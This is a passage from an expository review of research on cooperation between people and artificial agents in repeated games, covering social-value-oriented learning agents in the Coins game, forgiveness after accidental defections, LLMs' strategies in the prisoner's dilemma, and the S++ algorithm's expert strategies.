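Pulcu used how often each side cooperated after each outcome to project the payoffs each pair would reach if both kept playing the same way. The individualistic responder finished ahead of the person in 70% of pairs, and the prosocial one in 14%. Pulcu calls this a risk of "extinction", which is a strong word for a projected lower payoff, since nobody left the game. The projection also assumes that people stop adapting, but the students in Wang and colleagues' longest games kept changing their behavior for hundreds of rounds. The average differences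 in projected payoffs between people and responders were not statistically significant.

Pulcu also tested whether any of the 100 pairings contained a true zero-determinant strategy and found none, so the individualistic responder had gained its advantage without enforcing the kind of linear relation between payoffs that Press and Dyson described. That advantage was only over its partners. Under mutual cooperation, the individualistic responder earned less than the prosocial responder did.

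## Selfish and prosocial learning agents in the Coins game

Pulcu's computer responders had fixed preferences and could only accept or reject an offer. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2024), in *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation*, gave similar preferences to agents that had to learn how to act on them. In their game, players move around a room and choose a move five times a second. They trained one kind of agent to maximize its own points and another to maximize the pair's total. In three studies, 501 people played with the agents, rated them, and indicated which they preferred to play with.

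### How Coins works

In Coins, two players of different colors move around a small grid where coins in both colors appear at random. A player who steps onto a coin of either color collects it and gets 1 point. If the coin is the partner's color, the partner loses 2 points.

Collecting a coin of one's own color therefore raises the pair's total by 1, and taking one of the partner's coins lowers it by 1. A partner who would otherwise have collected that coin ends up 3 points worse off. Both players do better if each leaves the other's coins alone, but at any moment a player gains by taking whatever coin is nearest.

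These are the incentives of a prisoner's dilemma, but no move is labeled "cooperate". Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017) explain in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* that cooperation in such games is a sequence of choices, so an agent's objective and its skill can vary separately. For example, an agent may try to take its partner's coins but be bad at reaching them.

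### Social value orientation as a reward

McKee, Bai and Fiske set each agent's objective through its social value orientation, written as an angle θ:

U = (own points) · cos θ + (partner's points) · sin θ.

Dividing this by cos θ gives the agent's own points plus tan θ times the partner's, so tan θ is the weight w used earlier to compare objectives. The selfish agents had θ = 0°, so w was 0, while the prosocial agents had θ = 45°, so w was 1 and they maximized the joint payoff. Taking one of the partner's coins is worth cos θ − 2 sin θ to the agent, which is 1 for a selfish agent and −0.71 for a prosocial one. Taking the coin stops being worthwhile at about 27°.

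The formula revises one from McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. That version turned the points that players actually received into an angle, then penalized the agent for missing a target angle:

θ(R) = arctan(others' average points / own points)

U = own points − k · |target angle − θ(R)|,

where k sets the size of the penalty. A target of 45° here means equal earnings, because the arctangent of 1 is 45°. Suppose an agent can choose between 5 points for each player and a split that gives itself 3 and its partner 9. With a target of 45°, the earlier formula favors the equal split, which gives the agent more points and no penalty. The later formula favors the unequal split, which has the larger total. The label "prosocial" therefore covers two different objectives, although both papers use an angle of 45° for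 it.

### What the agents learned from self-play

McKee, Bai and Fiske trained the agents by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing with copies of itself. The selfish agents soon became good at collecting coins but never learned to leave their partner's coins alone. Their combined score stayed around zero throughout training, as would be expected if both players ignored color, because about half of the coins they collected would add 1 to the total and the other half would subtract 1. The prosocial agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they learned to avoid their partner's, and their combined score rose markedly.

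Each agent's neural network carried a memory from one step to the next, so a selfish agent could in principle have learned to reciprocate. But as Lerer and Peysakhovich point out, both players always defecting is still an equilibrium when agents have memory. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners also ended up in that equilibrium.

The prosocial agents' cooperation did not depend on reciprocity, because their reward penalized taking the partner's coins whatever the partner did. Self-play also gave them little reason to learn retaliation, since their partners were learning to leave their coins alone, and McKee, Bai and Fiske did not build in a mechanism for it. Lerer and Peysakhovich had built an agent with such a mechanism. It learns one policy with a selfish reward and another with a joint reward, and starts with the cooperative one. It then estimates how much its partner has gained by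 defecting. Once this passes a threshold, the agent switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained, then returns to cooperating. This extends tit-for-tat to games whose moves are not labeled as cooperation or defection.

### Four agents and three studies

The second manipulation made some agents error-prone. On each move, the program had a 50% chance of replacing the agent's choice with a random one of the five available actions (standing still or moving in one of four directions). A random action matches the chosen one a fifth of the time, so these agents still made their chosen move about 60% of the time. The errors occurred only after training, so they changed the agents' behavior without changing what they had learned to pursue. Error-prone agents collected fewer coins, and error-prone prosocial agents avoided their partner's coins less reliably.

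The two manipulations gave four agents, each either selfish or prosocial and either steady or error-prone. McKee, Bai and Fiske expected the objective to affect how warm an agent seemed and the errors to affect how competent it seemed. Psychologists treat warmth (whether someone's intentions are good) and competence (how well they can carry them out) as the two main dimensions on which people judge others.

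In the first study, 101 people each played 12 one-minute games, three with each agent, and earned 10 cents a point. People could recognize an agent by its color, but the interface labeled it only "co-player A" or "co-player B". The screen showed the last three coins collected but not a running score. After every game, people rated the agent's warmth and competence from 1 to 5. After every second game, they said which of the last two agents they preferred.

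The second study repeated this with 99 people and added 2 points to each player's score for every coin either player collected, so that nobody could lose points. Taking a coin that the partner would otherwise have collected still left the taker 1 point better off and the partner 3 points worse off. But taking a coin that the partner would never have reached no longer lowered the partner's score, whereas before it had lowered it by 2 points. People scored about 27 points more per game than in the first study. Since each coin now gave both players 2 more points, this suggests that the two players collected about 14 coins a game between them.

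The next table gives the average ratings from the first study. Each row combines two agents.

| Agents | Warmth | Competence |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1.75 | 3.42 |
| Prosocial | 3.52 | 3.10 |
| Steady | 2.55 | 3.53 |
| Error-prone | 2.73 | 3.00 |

People rated the prosocial agents twice as warm as the selfish ones, and the difference was also large in both later studies. In the third study, people rated the agents after only one minute of play, so the effect of the objective was evidently visible in how the agents moved. It would have been harder to see in the trust game run by Dezfouli and colleagues, where the selfish and fair trustees both began with generous repayments. A selfish agent in Coins has no reason to be generous early on, because it never learned in training that restraint could increase its reward.

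### Which agents people preferred

In the first two studies, people preferred both prosocial agents to both selfish ones. Between the two selfish agents, they preferred the error-prone one.

Stating a preference has no consequences for the participant, so the third study gave people a real choice. Each of 301 people played one game with a randomly assigned agent, under the second study's payoffs, and rated the agent. They then chose whether to play another paid game with the same agent or alone. This tested partner choice, the freedom to leave a partner instead of having to respond within the game. People's choices followed the same ranking of agents as the stated preferences.

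McKee, Bai and Fiske compared three ways of predicting these preferences. The table shows how well each one fit the data (a higher R² is better). The third study used a different version of R², so its column cannot be compared with the others.

| Predictor | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which agents the person met | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| The person's score | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.10 |
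| Perceived warmth and competence | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

Ratings predicted preferences better than scores did in all three studies, mainly because of the warmth ratings. In the third study, each extra point of perceived warmth multiplied the odds of choosing the agent again by 2.1, while each extra point scored multiplied them by 1.06. Warmth remained a significant predictor when the researchers controlled for score.

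They conclude that how a partner comes across matters in addition to the payoff. However, the comparison gives ratings an advantage over scores, because people never saw a running score, and both the ratings and the preferences were their own judgments. Someone who has just decided they dislike an agent may rate it as cold for that reason. A warmth rating may also contain information about future earnings, since an agent that has just chased a person's coins will probably do so again, and the person's score from a single minute is a noisy guide to that.

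Other evidence supports a separate role for warmth. In *Low perceived warmth of AI agents reduces trust towards them*, Samson and Zaleśkiewicz (2026) manipulated the warmth and competence of human and AI trustees in a trust game with a representative sample of 400 US residents. People trusted AI trustees less than human ones, especially when the trustees were low in warmth.

### Why people preferred the clumsy selfish agent

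The payoffs explain much of the preference for the error-prone selfish agent, which does less harm because it takes fewer of the person's coins. Suppose seven coins of each color appear in a game and the person collects only their own color. With a prosocial partner, who leaves all seven, the person scores 7. An efficient selfish agent might take three of them, leaving the person with 4 − 6 = −2. An error-prone one might take only one, leaving 6 − 2 = 4. Each coin the agent fails to take is worth 3 points to the person.

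Errors may also have made the selfish agent seem warmer. In the first study, the effect of errors on perceived warmth depended strongly on the agent's objective. The reported statistics imply that errors raised warmth ratings by roughly 0.6 points for one kind of agent and lowered them by about 0.3 points for the other. The selfish agent's ratings presumably rose, because its errors spared some of the person's coins, whereas the prosocial agent's errors led it to take some by accident.

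In the first two studies, people liked an agent less the more competent they thought it was, even after controlling for score and warmth. The researchers had expected the opposite. In the third study, perceived competence had no significant effect on whether people chose to play with the agent again.

McKee, Bai and Fiske suggest that their instructions may have emphasized the competitive side of the game, leading people to see selfishness as competence. Consistent with this, people in the first study rated selfish agents as more competent than prosocial ones. A high competence rating may therefore have meant that the agent was good at collecting coins, including the person's own. The researchers also note that their findings may depend on the particular algorithm and settings. They tested only two angles and two error rates with people, so the results do not show how many errors people would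 tolerate from a prosocial agent.

### Whether people changed how they played

The studies measured what people thought of the agents and whether they wanted to play again. McKee, Bai and Fiske did not report how many of each agent's coins people took or people's average score with each agent, so it is unknown whether people cooperated more with the prosocial agents.

People's comments suggest that they responded to the agents in different ways. One participant felt bad about an agent that had been "too nice" and tried not to take many points from it. Another took coins from a prosocial agent because it was easy, and felt guilty afterwards. The selfish agents provoked anger. One person wanted to download the program's code and erase the character, and complained that both players could have gained by collecting their own colors.

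Counting how many of the agent's coins each person took in each game would have shown which response was more common and whether restraint lasted over a person's three games with the same agent. McKee, Bai and Fiske say that the expressions of guilt conflict with other research that found people keen to exploit benevolent AI. But people who felt guilty after taking coins may still have exploited the agent.

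In the third study, the objective did affect behavior in one way, as people were more willing to continue with a prosocial partner. Students facing the extortionate programs could resist only by defecting, but people who can choose their partners can also leave. When people have that choice, an agent with a selfish objective may lose future games as well as cooperation within each game.

### Other agents trained on social rewards

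Researchers had been building social preferences into learning agents for several years before the Coins studies. Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents on the inequity-averse reward described earlier, which has separate penalties for being ahead and behind. The agents collected apples in two games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some agents leave the orchard to clean a polluted water supply. In Harvest, apples regrow only if agents leave enough nearby ones unpicked. In both games, an agent could give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. Purely selfish learners failed to sustain cooperation in either game.

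Different penalties helped in different games. In Cleanup, a penalty for being ahead worked well. An agent with too many apples could narrow the gap by cleaning, which produced apples for the others, and in groups of five, two agents ended up doing most of the cleaning. In Harvest, a penalty for being behind worked better, and one agent with this penalty in a group of five was enough. It fined agents that picked too much, which protected the apples, but the group lost a lot of its earnings to fines.

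McKee, Gemp and colleagues tested their target-angle reward in Cleanup and a variant of Harvest, drawing groups of five from populations of 30 agents. In Cleanup, groups from all-selfish populations averaged a total of −10 points a game, and groups whose agents all had a target of 45° averaged 1. The formula doesn't penalize agents that earn almost nothing if they earn it equally, which may be why the 45° target helped so little. Groups of agents with a target of 90°, which favors the others' earnings over the agent's own, averaged 564, although a few members received most of the points. Populations with varied targets averaging 75° did best, at 1,939.

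In a paper posted in July 2026 but prepared for a 2022 conference, Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for others' earnings with concern for equality. For two players, their reward is

U = (α · own^ρ + (1 − α) · partner's^ρ)^(1/ρ).

α is the weight on the agent's own earnings, and ρ controls how much inequality matters. When ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary weighted sum, and lower values favor equality. (Wei and colleagues describe 0 as the value at which inequality stops mattering, but in their formula it is 1.) With α and ρ both at 0.5, 5 points each is worth 5, while 9 points for one player and 1 for the other is worth 4. The agents apply the formula to the rewards that follow each decision, whereas Hughes and colleagues' agents compared rewards already received.

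Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a harder version of Cleanup, in which attempts to clean failed half the time. They ran ten trials with each kind of reward:

| Reward | Trials in which both agents cleaned | Group reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Altruism and fairness combined | 9 | 0.31 |
| Joint payoff | 0 | 0.18 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 | 0.14 |
| Own payoff | 0 | 0.12 |

The agents trained to maximize the joint payoff earned a smaller total than agents trained on the combined reward. In each joint-payoff pair, one agent cleaned while the other collected apples. An agent with a shared reward benefits from its partner's work whether or not it contributes, so it may never learn to do its part. Training an agent to maximize the joint total therefore doesn't guarantee that it will learn to do so. Agents trained on the combined reward also earned the most in Harvest, but that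 comparison used only one training run per method.

The formulas in these studies all use the other players' rewards, which an agent outside a simulation may not be able to observe. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) explores social preferences that do not require this information.

Of these studies, only McKee, Bai and Fiske's tested agents with people. Hughes and colleagues; McKee, Gemp and colleagues; and Wei and colleagues tested theirs only with other agents, and performance with other agents may not carry over to human partners. Hughes and colleagues found that agents with a penalty for being ahead were easy to exploit, and that they sustained cooperation only when most or all of the group shared the penalty.

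## Forced and mistaken moves, and how each side recovers

McKee, Bai and Fiske replaced some of their agents' moves with random ones in Coins, where a player loses only a point or two from a stray step and the game carries on. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, one wrong move can end cooperation for good, because the partner's next move may depend on it. Game theorists call such a move a tremble, whether the player pressed the wrong button or an experimenter reversed the player's choice. A tremble reveals nothing about the player's strategy or objective, but the partner usually sees only the move and not what caused it.

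### One wrong defection

Suppose A and B are playing a repeated game with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both follow the same strategy, and they cooperate until something forces A to defect. The table starts with that round and lists A's move followed by B's.

| Strategy of both players | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | D C | C D | D C | C D | D C |
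| Grim trigger | D C | C D | D D | D D | D D |
| Win-stay lose-shift | D C | D D | C C | C C | C C |

Two tit-for-tat players copy each other's last move, so an accidental defection passes back and forth. Each player earns 5 and 0 in alternate rounds, an average of 2.5 instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation. A second accident can lead to mutual cooperation or mutual defection, which then lasts until the next accident. If accidents keep happening, however rarely, the pair spends a quarter of its rounds in each of the four outcomes over the long run, and each player averages 2.25.

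Two grim trigger players never recover from a forced or mistaken defection. If A defects this way in round 1, B defects from round 2 onward. A still cooperates in round 2, because B had not yet defected, but from round 3 both defect and earn 1 point a round.

Under win-stay lose-shift, A earned 5 and repeats its defection, while B earned 0 and switches to defection. Both then earn 1 and switch back to cooperation, so recovery takes only one round of mutual defection. Over the first two rounds, A earns 6 points, the same as without the mistake, but B earns 1 instead of 6. A therefore has little reason not to defect on purpose.

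### How much to forgive

Generous tit-for-tat stops the echo by forgiving some defections. Forgiving more often ends the echo sooner but makes deliberate defection more attractive, so the best rate is the highest one that still deters it. Molander's formula gives a rate of one third for these payoffs.

A partner who deliberately defects once and then returns to cooperating earns 5 points instead of 3 in the first round, a gain of 2. In the next round, the generous player retaliates with probability 1 − q, which would lose the partner 3 points. The partner gains nothing on average if 3(1 − q) is at least 2, so q can be no more than 1/3. A partner who defects in every round averages 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, which is no more than the 3 points from cooperating if q is at most 1/2. Deterring both kinds of defection requires q to be at most 1/3. If two generous players both use q = 1/3, an accidental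 defection leads to an average of three lopsided rounds, including the accident itself.

This calculation gives later rounds the same weight as the present one. If the game may end, the threat of retaliation is weaker and the limit becomes 1 − 2/(3δ), which is about 26% when δ is 0.9. The limit is zero when δ is 2/3, because even strict tit-for-tat then only just deters a single defection.

Contrite tit-for-tat ends the echo without forgiving at random. It works like tit-for-tat, except that a player who defected without provocation accepts the partner's retaliation and keeps cooperating. After A's forced defection, B retaliates in round 2, A does not retaliate in turn, and both cooperate from round 3. Each player earns 5 points over the first two rounds, compared with 6 for uninterrupted cooperation.

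Unlike generous tit-for-tat, this works only if the players agree on who was at fault. They can agree if both see the actual moves, as when a button misfires. But suppose B misreads A's cooperation as defection. B retaliates, A sees an unprovoked defection and retaliates too, and the two then take turns defecting as strict tit-for-tat players do, each believing that the other started it.

### People whose moves sometimes misfire

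Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, studied how people cope with such errors. They had 384 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which a computer sometimes reversed their moves. After each round, the game had a 7/8 chance of continuing, for an expected length of eight rounds, and people changed partners between games. A player who cooperated gave up 2 points, and the partner received 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session.

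In the main sessions, the computer reversed one move in eight. In two other sets of sessions, both with the benefit of 8 points, it reversed one move in sixteen in one set and none in the other. People knew the error rate, and the computer told them when it had reversed their own move. They saw their partner's final move, but not whether the computer had reversed it.

An error rate of 1/8 makes it hard for strict strategies to sustain cooperation. Two players who intend to cooperate get through a round without an error only about 77% of the time, so the first accidental defection comes after about four rounds on average. Two grim trigger players would then spend the second half of a typical game in mutual defection.

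The next table compares the three error rates when the benefit was 8 points. It uses the last four games of each session, when people had some experience.

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperation right after the partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after punishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Fudenberg and colleagues call the behavior in the third column leniency and the behavior in the fourth forgiveness. Both were more common when errors could occur, and people cooperated about as often at the lower error rate as they did without errors. People were also, if anything, more lenient at an error rate of 1/16 than at 1/8, which the researchers found surprising.

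People also cooperated more when the benefit of cooperation was larger. At an error rate of 1/8, they cooperated in 32% of rounds when the benefit was 3 points and in 49% to 61% when it was higher. Defecting throughout was the only equilibrium at 3 points. Most of the increase came between 3 and 4 points, but tit-for-tat becomes safer than constant defection only at 5. This risk-dominance threshold, which predicts cooperation well in games without errors, predicted it less well here.

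Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which of 20 strategies best described people's play. Many people used lenient strategies, such as tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, or versions of grim trigger that defect permanently only after two or three rounds with a defection. When the benefit was 8 points and the error rate was 1/8, lenient strategies accounted for 63% of people and strict tit-for-tat for 7%. Nobody appeared to use win-stay lose-shift, perhaps because cooperating after mutual defection seems unnatural. Contrite tit-for-tat was not among the 20 candidates.

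Leniency requires a memory of more than one round, because the chance that a defection was an accident depends on the partner's earlier moves. Suppose that four in five partners always intend to cooperate, the rest always intend to defect, and each makes the wrong move one time in eight. If a partner defects in the first round, there is a 36% chance that it was an accident. If a partner cooperates twice and then defects, the chance is 97%, because a partner who always intends to defect would have had to cooperate by accident twice.

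Lenient strategies also earned more points. Given how others played in the same sessions, tit-for-two-tats would earn an average of 29.7 points a game, strict tit-for-tat 29.0, win-stay lose-shift 25.4, grim trigger 24.0 and constant defection 21.0. Even so, 23% of people played constant defection. Someone who never cooperates may never discover that cooperating earns more, and errors make the partner's intentions harder to learn. A player could have exploited the lenient strategies by defecting first and then playing tit-for-two-tats, but at this benefit level the gain would have been only 0.2%, and nobody seemed to try it.

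Fudenberg and colleagues conclude that people were lenient mainly for strategic reasons, which means that an agent maximizing only its own payoff should have been lenient with them too. After the games, everyone decided how much money to share with a stranger, and those who gave more had been no more lenient than those who gave less. Fehr and Schmidt's inequity-aversion formula also assigns little value to lenient strategies in these games. Camerer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2016, and FORRT's public database of replications lists the attempt as successful in its entry *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*.

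### Cooperating with a partner that cannot forgive

Participants in Duffy and colleagues' study knew they were playing a grim trigger program and had to pass a quiz on its rule before they started. In each round, the screen also showed them the program's move before they chose their own, so they didn't have to guess what it would do or whether it deserved kindness. Cooperating in every round was best when δ was above 0.5, and defecting in every round was best when δ was lower.

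Each person played 24 games, four at each of six values of δ. The table gives the share of people who cooperated in the first round at three of these values. The last column gives the share who, in at least one game, defected and later cooperated again.

| Group | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.4 | Highest δ | Cooperated after triggering punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 students, online | 10% | over half | 76% (δ = 0.7) | 52% |
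| 149 online workers | 26% | over half | 74% (δ = 0.7) | 54% |
| 101 students, in a laboratory | 15% | nearly half | 78% (δ = 0.85) | 60% |

(The paper's introduction gives 40% for the last group, but its detailed results show that this is the share who never did so.)

People responded to δ gradually, without the sharp change at 0.5 that theory predicts. Cooperating after the program had begun its punishment is harder to explain, since it earned 15 points a round instead of 30 and could not change the program's behavior. Some people may have pressed the wrong button or wanted to check that the program did what the screen showed. But between a quarter and a third of each group cooperated during punishment in at least three games. This became less common with experience but did not disappear, and people who scored higher on a test of careful reasoning did it less.

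Duffy and colleagues explain such mistakes by inattention. In their model, people who find a decision hard to work out rely more on what cooperation usually earns them outside the laboratory. Most real partners respond when someone who has defected starts cooperating again, so trying to repair cooperation is often a sensible habit, though it doesn't work against grim trigger.

Many people also cooperated for a while and then defected for the rest of the game, apparently expecting it to end soon. People did this more often as they gained experience. A partner who didn't know their reasons could not have told the first of these defections from an accident.

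### GPT-4 and a single defection

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested whether GPT-4 would forgive a single defection. They described a ten-round prisoner's dilemma to it in words, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0. Its partner was a program that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round and defected in the rest.

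GPT-4 gained by not forgiving the first defection. It earned 0 points in the first round and 10 in each of the others, for a total of 90, compared with 72 if it had forgiven the program. The program earned 10 points instead of 82, so their combined total was 100 instead of 154.

GPT-4 remained unforgiving when Akata and colleagues changed the names and order of the options, the units of payment and the story around the game. When they told it that the partner would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in every round, so its unforgiving play did not come from failing to expect cooperation.

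By contrast, GPT-4 began to cooperate again after the defection when it was told that the other player could make mistakes. This gave it an innocent reason for the defection but no guarantee about later rounds, whereas the first prompt described a partner that would cooperate whatever happened, and so was safe to exploit.

Akata and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4 that predicted its partner's move before choosing its own. In their experiment, 195 people each played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and ten of a coordination game like Bach or Stravinsky, some with ordinary GPT-4 and others with the version that predicted first. The researchers told them that their partner would be either a person or an artificial agent, although it was always GPT-4. In the prisoner's dilemma, people and GPT-4 cooperated with each other slightly more often when GPT-4 predicted first, but people's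 scores did not differ measurably. People were also more likely to think this version was human.

The experiment with people did not include the prompt about mistakes or force a move on either side, so it does not show how a person and GPT-4 would recover from an accidental defection. The game also had a known last round, which makes constant defection the equilibrium and gives players less reason to forgive than the uncertain endings in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment.

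GPT-4 is now an old model. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and the first version of *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023) appeared that May.

### Newer models

In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told each model what both players had done in the previous round and asked for its next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt did not give the number of rounds. All five models cooperated after mutual cooperation but differed after a defection.

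The table shows how often four of them cooperated. The last column applies these rates to two copies of the same model after one forced defection, assuming each copy responds only to the previous round.

| Model | After only the partner defected | After only the model defected | After both defected | Two copies after one forced defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 100% | 100% | Alternate like tit-for-tat |
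| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% | Defect for good |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 2% | 42% | Recover in 9 or 10 rounds on average |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26% | 98% | 56% | Recover in about 4 rounds on average |

The fifth model, GPT-5, fell between Claude's strategy and win-stay lose-shift. Claude's strategy is called Forgiver because it always cooperates after a round of mutual defection. But two copies of it would not recover from a single forced defection, because they would never reach mutual defection. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude also defected after mutual cooperation if the partner had exploited it in the round before.

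Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, measured responses during play, mostly in ten-round games with a known end. Some of the 25 models he tested hardly responded to their partners at all:

| Model | Cooperation after the partner cooperated | Cooperation after the partner defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
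| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso likens Claude Opus 4.6 to tit-for-tat and Gemini 3 Flash to grim trigger because Claude forgave slightly more often, but this comparison is weakly supported. Both strategies defect immediately after a partner's defection, so a low figure in the last column fits either one. They differ in what they do once the partner has returned to cooperating, and the middle column mixes those rounds with rounds before anyone had defected. All the models in the table forgave less often than the one-third rate derived above, though that rate assumes a long game with no known end.

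Llama 3.3 70B also behaved differently in the two studies. It always cooperated after mutual cooperation in Pal and colleagues' tests, but rarely cooperated after a partner's cooperation in Affonso's. The wording of the prompt, the other games in Affonso's study and the known ending may all have contributed to the difference, so a cooperation rate from one setup does not describe a fixed trait of the model.

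How much of the past a model can see also affects how often it cooperates. In *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li et al., 2026), copies of seven openly available models played four social dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each. The researchers told every model to aim for the largest long-term reward and varied how many past rounds it could see, from none to 80. Cooperation fell as the visible history grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, and stayed at 95% or above in the other ten. The sharpest fall in the prisoner's dilemma was for GPT-OSS-20B, from 92.1% cooperation when it saw two past rounds to 20.6% when it saw 80.

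Liu and colleagues then kept the history just as long but replaced its contents with invented rounds of cooperation. Much of the lost cooperation returned, so the record of past defections had reduced cooperation more than the length of the text had. Training one model, Mistral-7B, on examples of forward-looking reasoning also raised its cooperation at the longest history by 15 to 79 percentage points, depending on the game. Many of these models kept reacting to old defections even though their stated objective never changed, whereas people in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment used longer memories to excuse an isolated defection.

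### Which objectives favor forgiveness

Whether an agent should forgive depends on its objective and on what it expects the partner to do next. Suppose an agent has been cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner, and the partner defects by accident. The agent knows it was an accident. The partner will cooperate in the next round because it copies the agent's last move.

The agent therefore faces the same choice as at the start of a game with tit-for-tat, so the earlier results apply. If it maximizes the joint payoff, it should forgive at every δ. If it maximizes its own payoff, it should forgive when δ is at least 2/3. If it maximizes its lead, it should defect from then on.

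An inequity-averse agent that compares running totals has reason to retaliate once. A contrite partner would accept the retaliation and both would go back to cooperating, but a strict tit-for-tat partner would retaliate in turn.

An agent that can't tell an accident from a deliberate defection has reason to retaliate sometimes, whether it maximizes its own payoff or the joint payoff. A partner that learns it can defect without consequence will defect more often, which lowers both the agent's payoff and the pair's total. In a known last round, though, an agent that maximizes only its own payoff has no reason to forgive a defection. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of the final rounds in Affonso's games and Gemini 3 Pro in none, but Claude may have cooperated only because it didn't reason about the ending.

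None of these objectives accounts for everything GPT-4 did. It defected permanently after one offense, which fits an agent that maximizes its own payoff or its lead. But it cooperated for all ten rounds with a program that always cooperated, even though defecting in just the last round would have earned it 2 more points and put it ahead. An agent that maximized the joint payoff would also have cooperated throughout, but it would have forgiven the first defection in the other case. GPT-4's moves are easier to describe with a strategy, grim trigger, than with an objective.

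An experimenter could separate the effect of an agent's objective from the effect of its moves by forcing the same wrong move on agents with different objectives. The closest studies do only part of this. McKee, Bai and Fiske had people play with selfish and prosocial agents that both made random errors, but did not report how people responded to a particular error. Pal and colleagues gave language models the same past moves and varied their goals, but included no human players. When the prompt told the models to get more points than the other agent, four of the five defected whatever had happened in the previous round, and Llama used grim trigger.

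In an earlier test, *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), instructions to be selfish or fair strongly affected how often pairs of GPT models cooperated over five rounds. After a round of mutual defection, however, both selfish and fair models seldom returned to cooperation. An instruction to be fair may therefore help an agent start cooperating without helping it resume cooperation after mutual defection.

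A fuller test with people would change one cooperative move by each agent to a defection, at the same point in the game, and tell only half of the participants that the move was an accident. If people forgave a prosocial agent more readily than a selfish one after the same accident, the agent's earlier play must have made them more forgiving. Comparing the two groups would show how much of people's retaliation depends on believing that the agent meant to defect.

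## A payoff-seeking algorithm that can talk

In *Cooperating with machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) built S# (pronounced "S sharp"), an algorithm that seeks only its own payoff but can send messages to its partner. When it retaliates, it can announce the penalty, name the offense and say when the penalty is over, so the partner doesn't have to guess why it retaliated. These messages are cheap talk, meaning that they are not binding and don't directly affect either player's payoff. S# cooperated with people about as well as people did with one another.

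### Why regret is a poor guide

S# extends S++, an algorithm that doesn't communicate with its partner, which Crandall introduced in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games* (2014). Crandall wanted an algorithm that would quickly learn to earn high payoffs with partners it knew nothing about. Many learning algorithms are designed to minimize regret, which is the gap between what a player earned and what its best alternative would have earned against the moves the partner actually made. This measure doesn't account for how the partner would have moved differently in response to that alternative.

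Crandall illustrates the problem with a 20-round prisoner's dilemma against tit-for-tat. A player earns 1 for defecting against a cooperator, 0.6 for mutual cooperation, 0.2 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Always cooperating earns an average of 0.6 a round, while always defecting earns 0.24. Yet the constant defector has no regret, because no other choices would have earned more against the same moves by tit-for-tat. The constant cooperator's regret is 0.4 a round, because defecting would have earned 1 if tit-for-tat had still cooperated every time. In fact, tit-for-tat would have responded by defecting. Foerster and colleagues' naive learners made a similar mistake.

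### The set of expert strategies

S++ begins by working out a set of ready-made strategies, called experts, from the game's payoffs. Most are built around a plan for both players. To find these plans, S++ calculates what a single player controlling both sides would do to maximize

ω · (own payoff) + (1 − ω) · (partner's payoff).

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a weight ω of 0.9 gives a plan in which the algorithm always exploits its partner. A weight of 0.5 gives mutual cooperation, and 0.1 gives a plan in which the partner always exploits the algorithm. S++ adds plans that alternate between two of these:

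| Plan | Algorithm's average | Partner's average |
|---|---|---|
| Always exploit the partner | 5 | 0 |
| Alternate exploitation and mutual cooperation | 4 | 1.5 |
| Mutual cooperation | 3 | 3 |
| Take turns exploiting each other | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Alternate being exploited and mutual cooperation | 1.5 | 4 |
| Always be exploited | 0 | 5 |

The algorithm keeps five plans, including the most equal one and, for each player, the plan that gives that player the most while leaving the other at least as much as it could guarantee itself. In this game each player can guarantee itself 1 point, so the best plan for the algorithm gives it 4 points and its partner 1.5. This is a form of extortion because, compared with mutual defection, the algorithm gains six times as much as its partner.

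Each plan becomes two experts. One plays its part of the plan without punishing a partner who departs from it. The other also plays its part, but punishes departures until the partner has earned less than it would have by sticking to the plan. If the plan is mutual cooperation, a partner who defects and keeps defecting earns 5 points and then 1 in each round of punishment. After two rounds of punishment it has 7 points instead of the 9 it would have earned by cooperating, so the punishment ends.

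The version that played with people had three more experts, for a total of 13. One maximizes its worst-case payoff, and another learns the partner's habits and plays the best reply to them. This learner soon starts defecting in every round against someone who always cooperates.

### A payoff that is good enough

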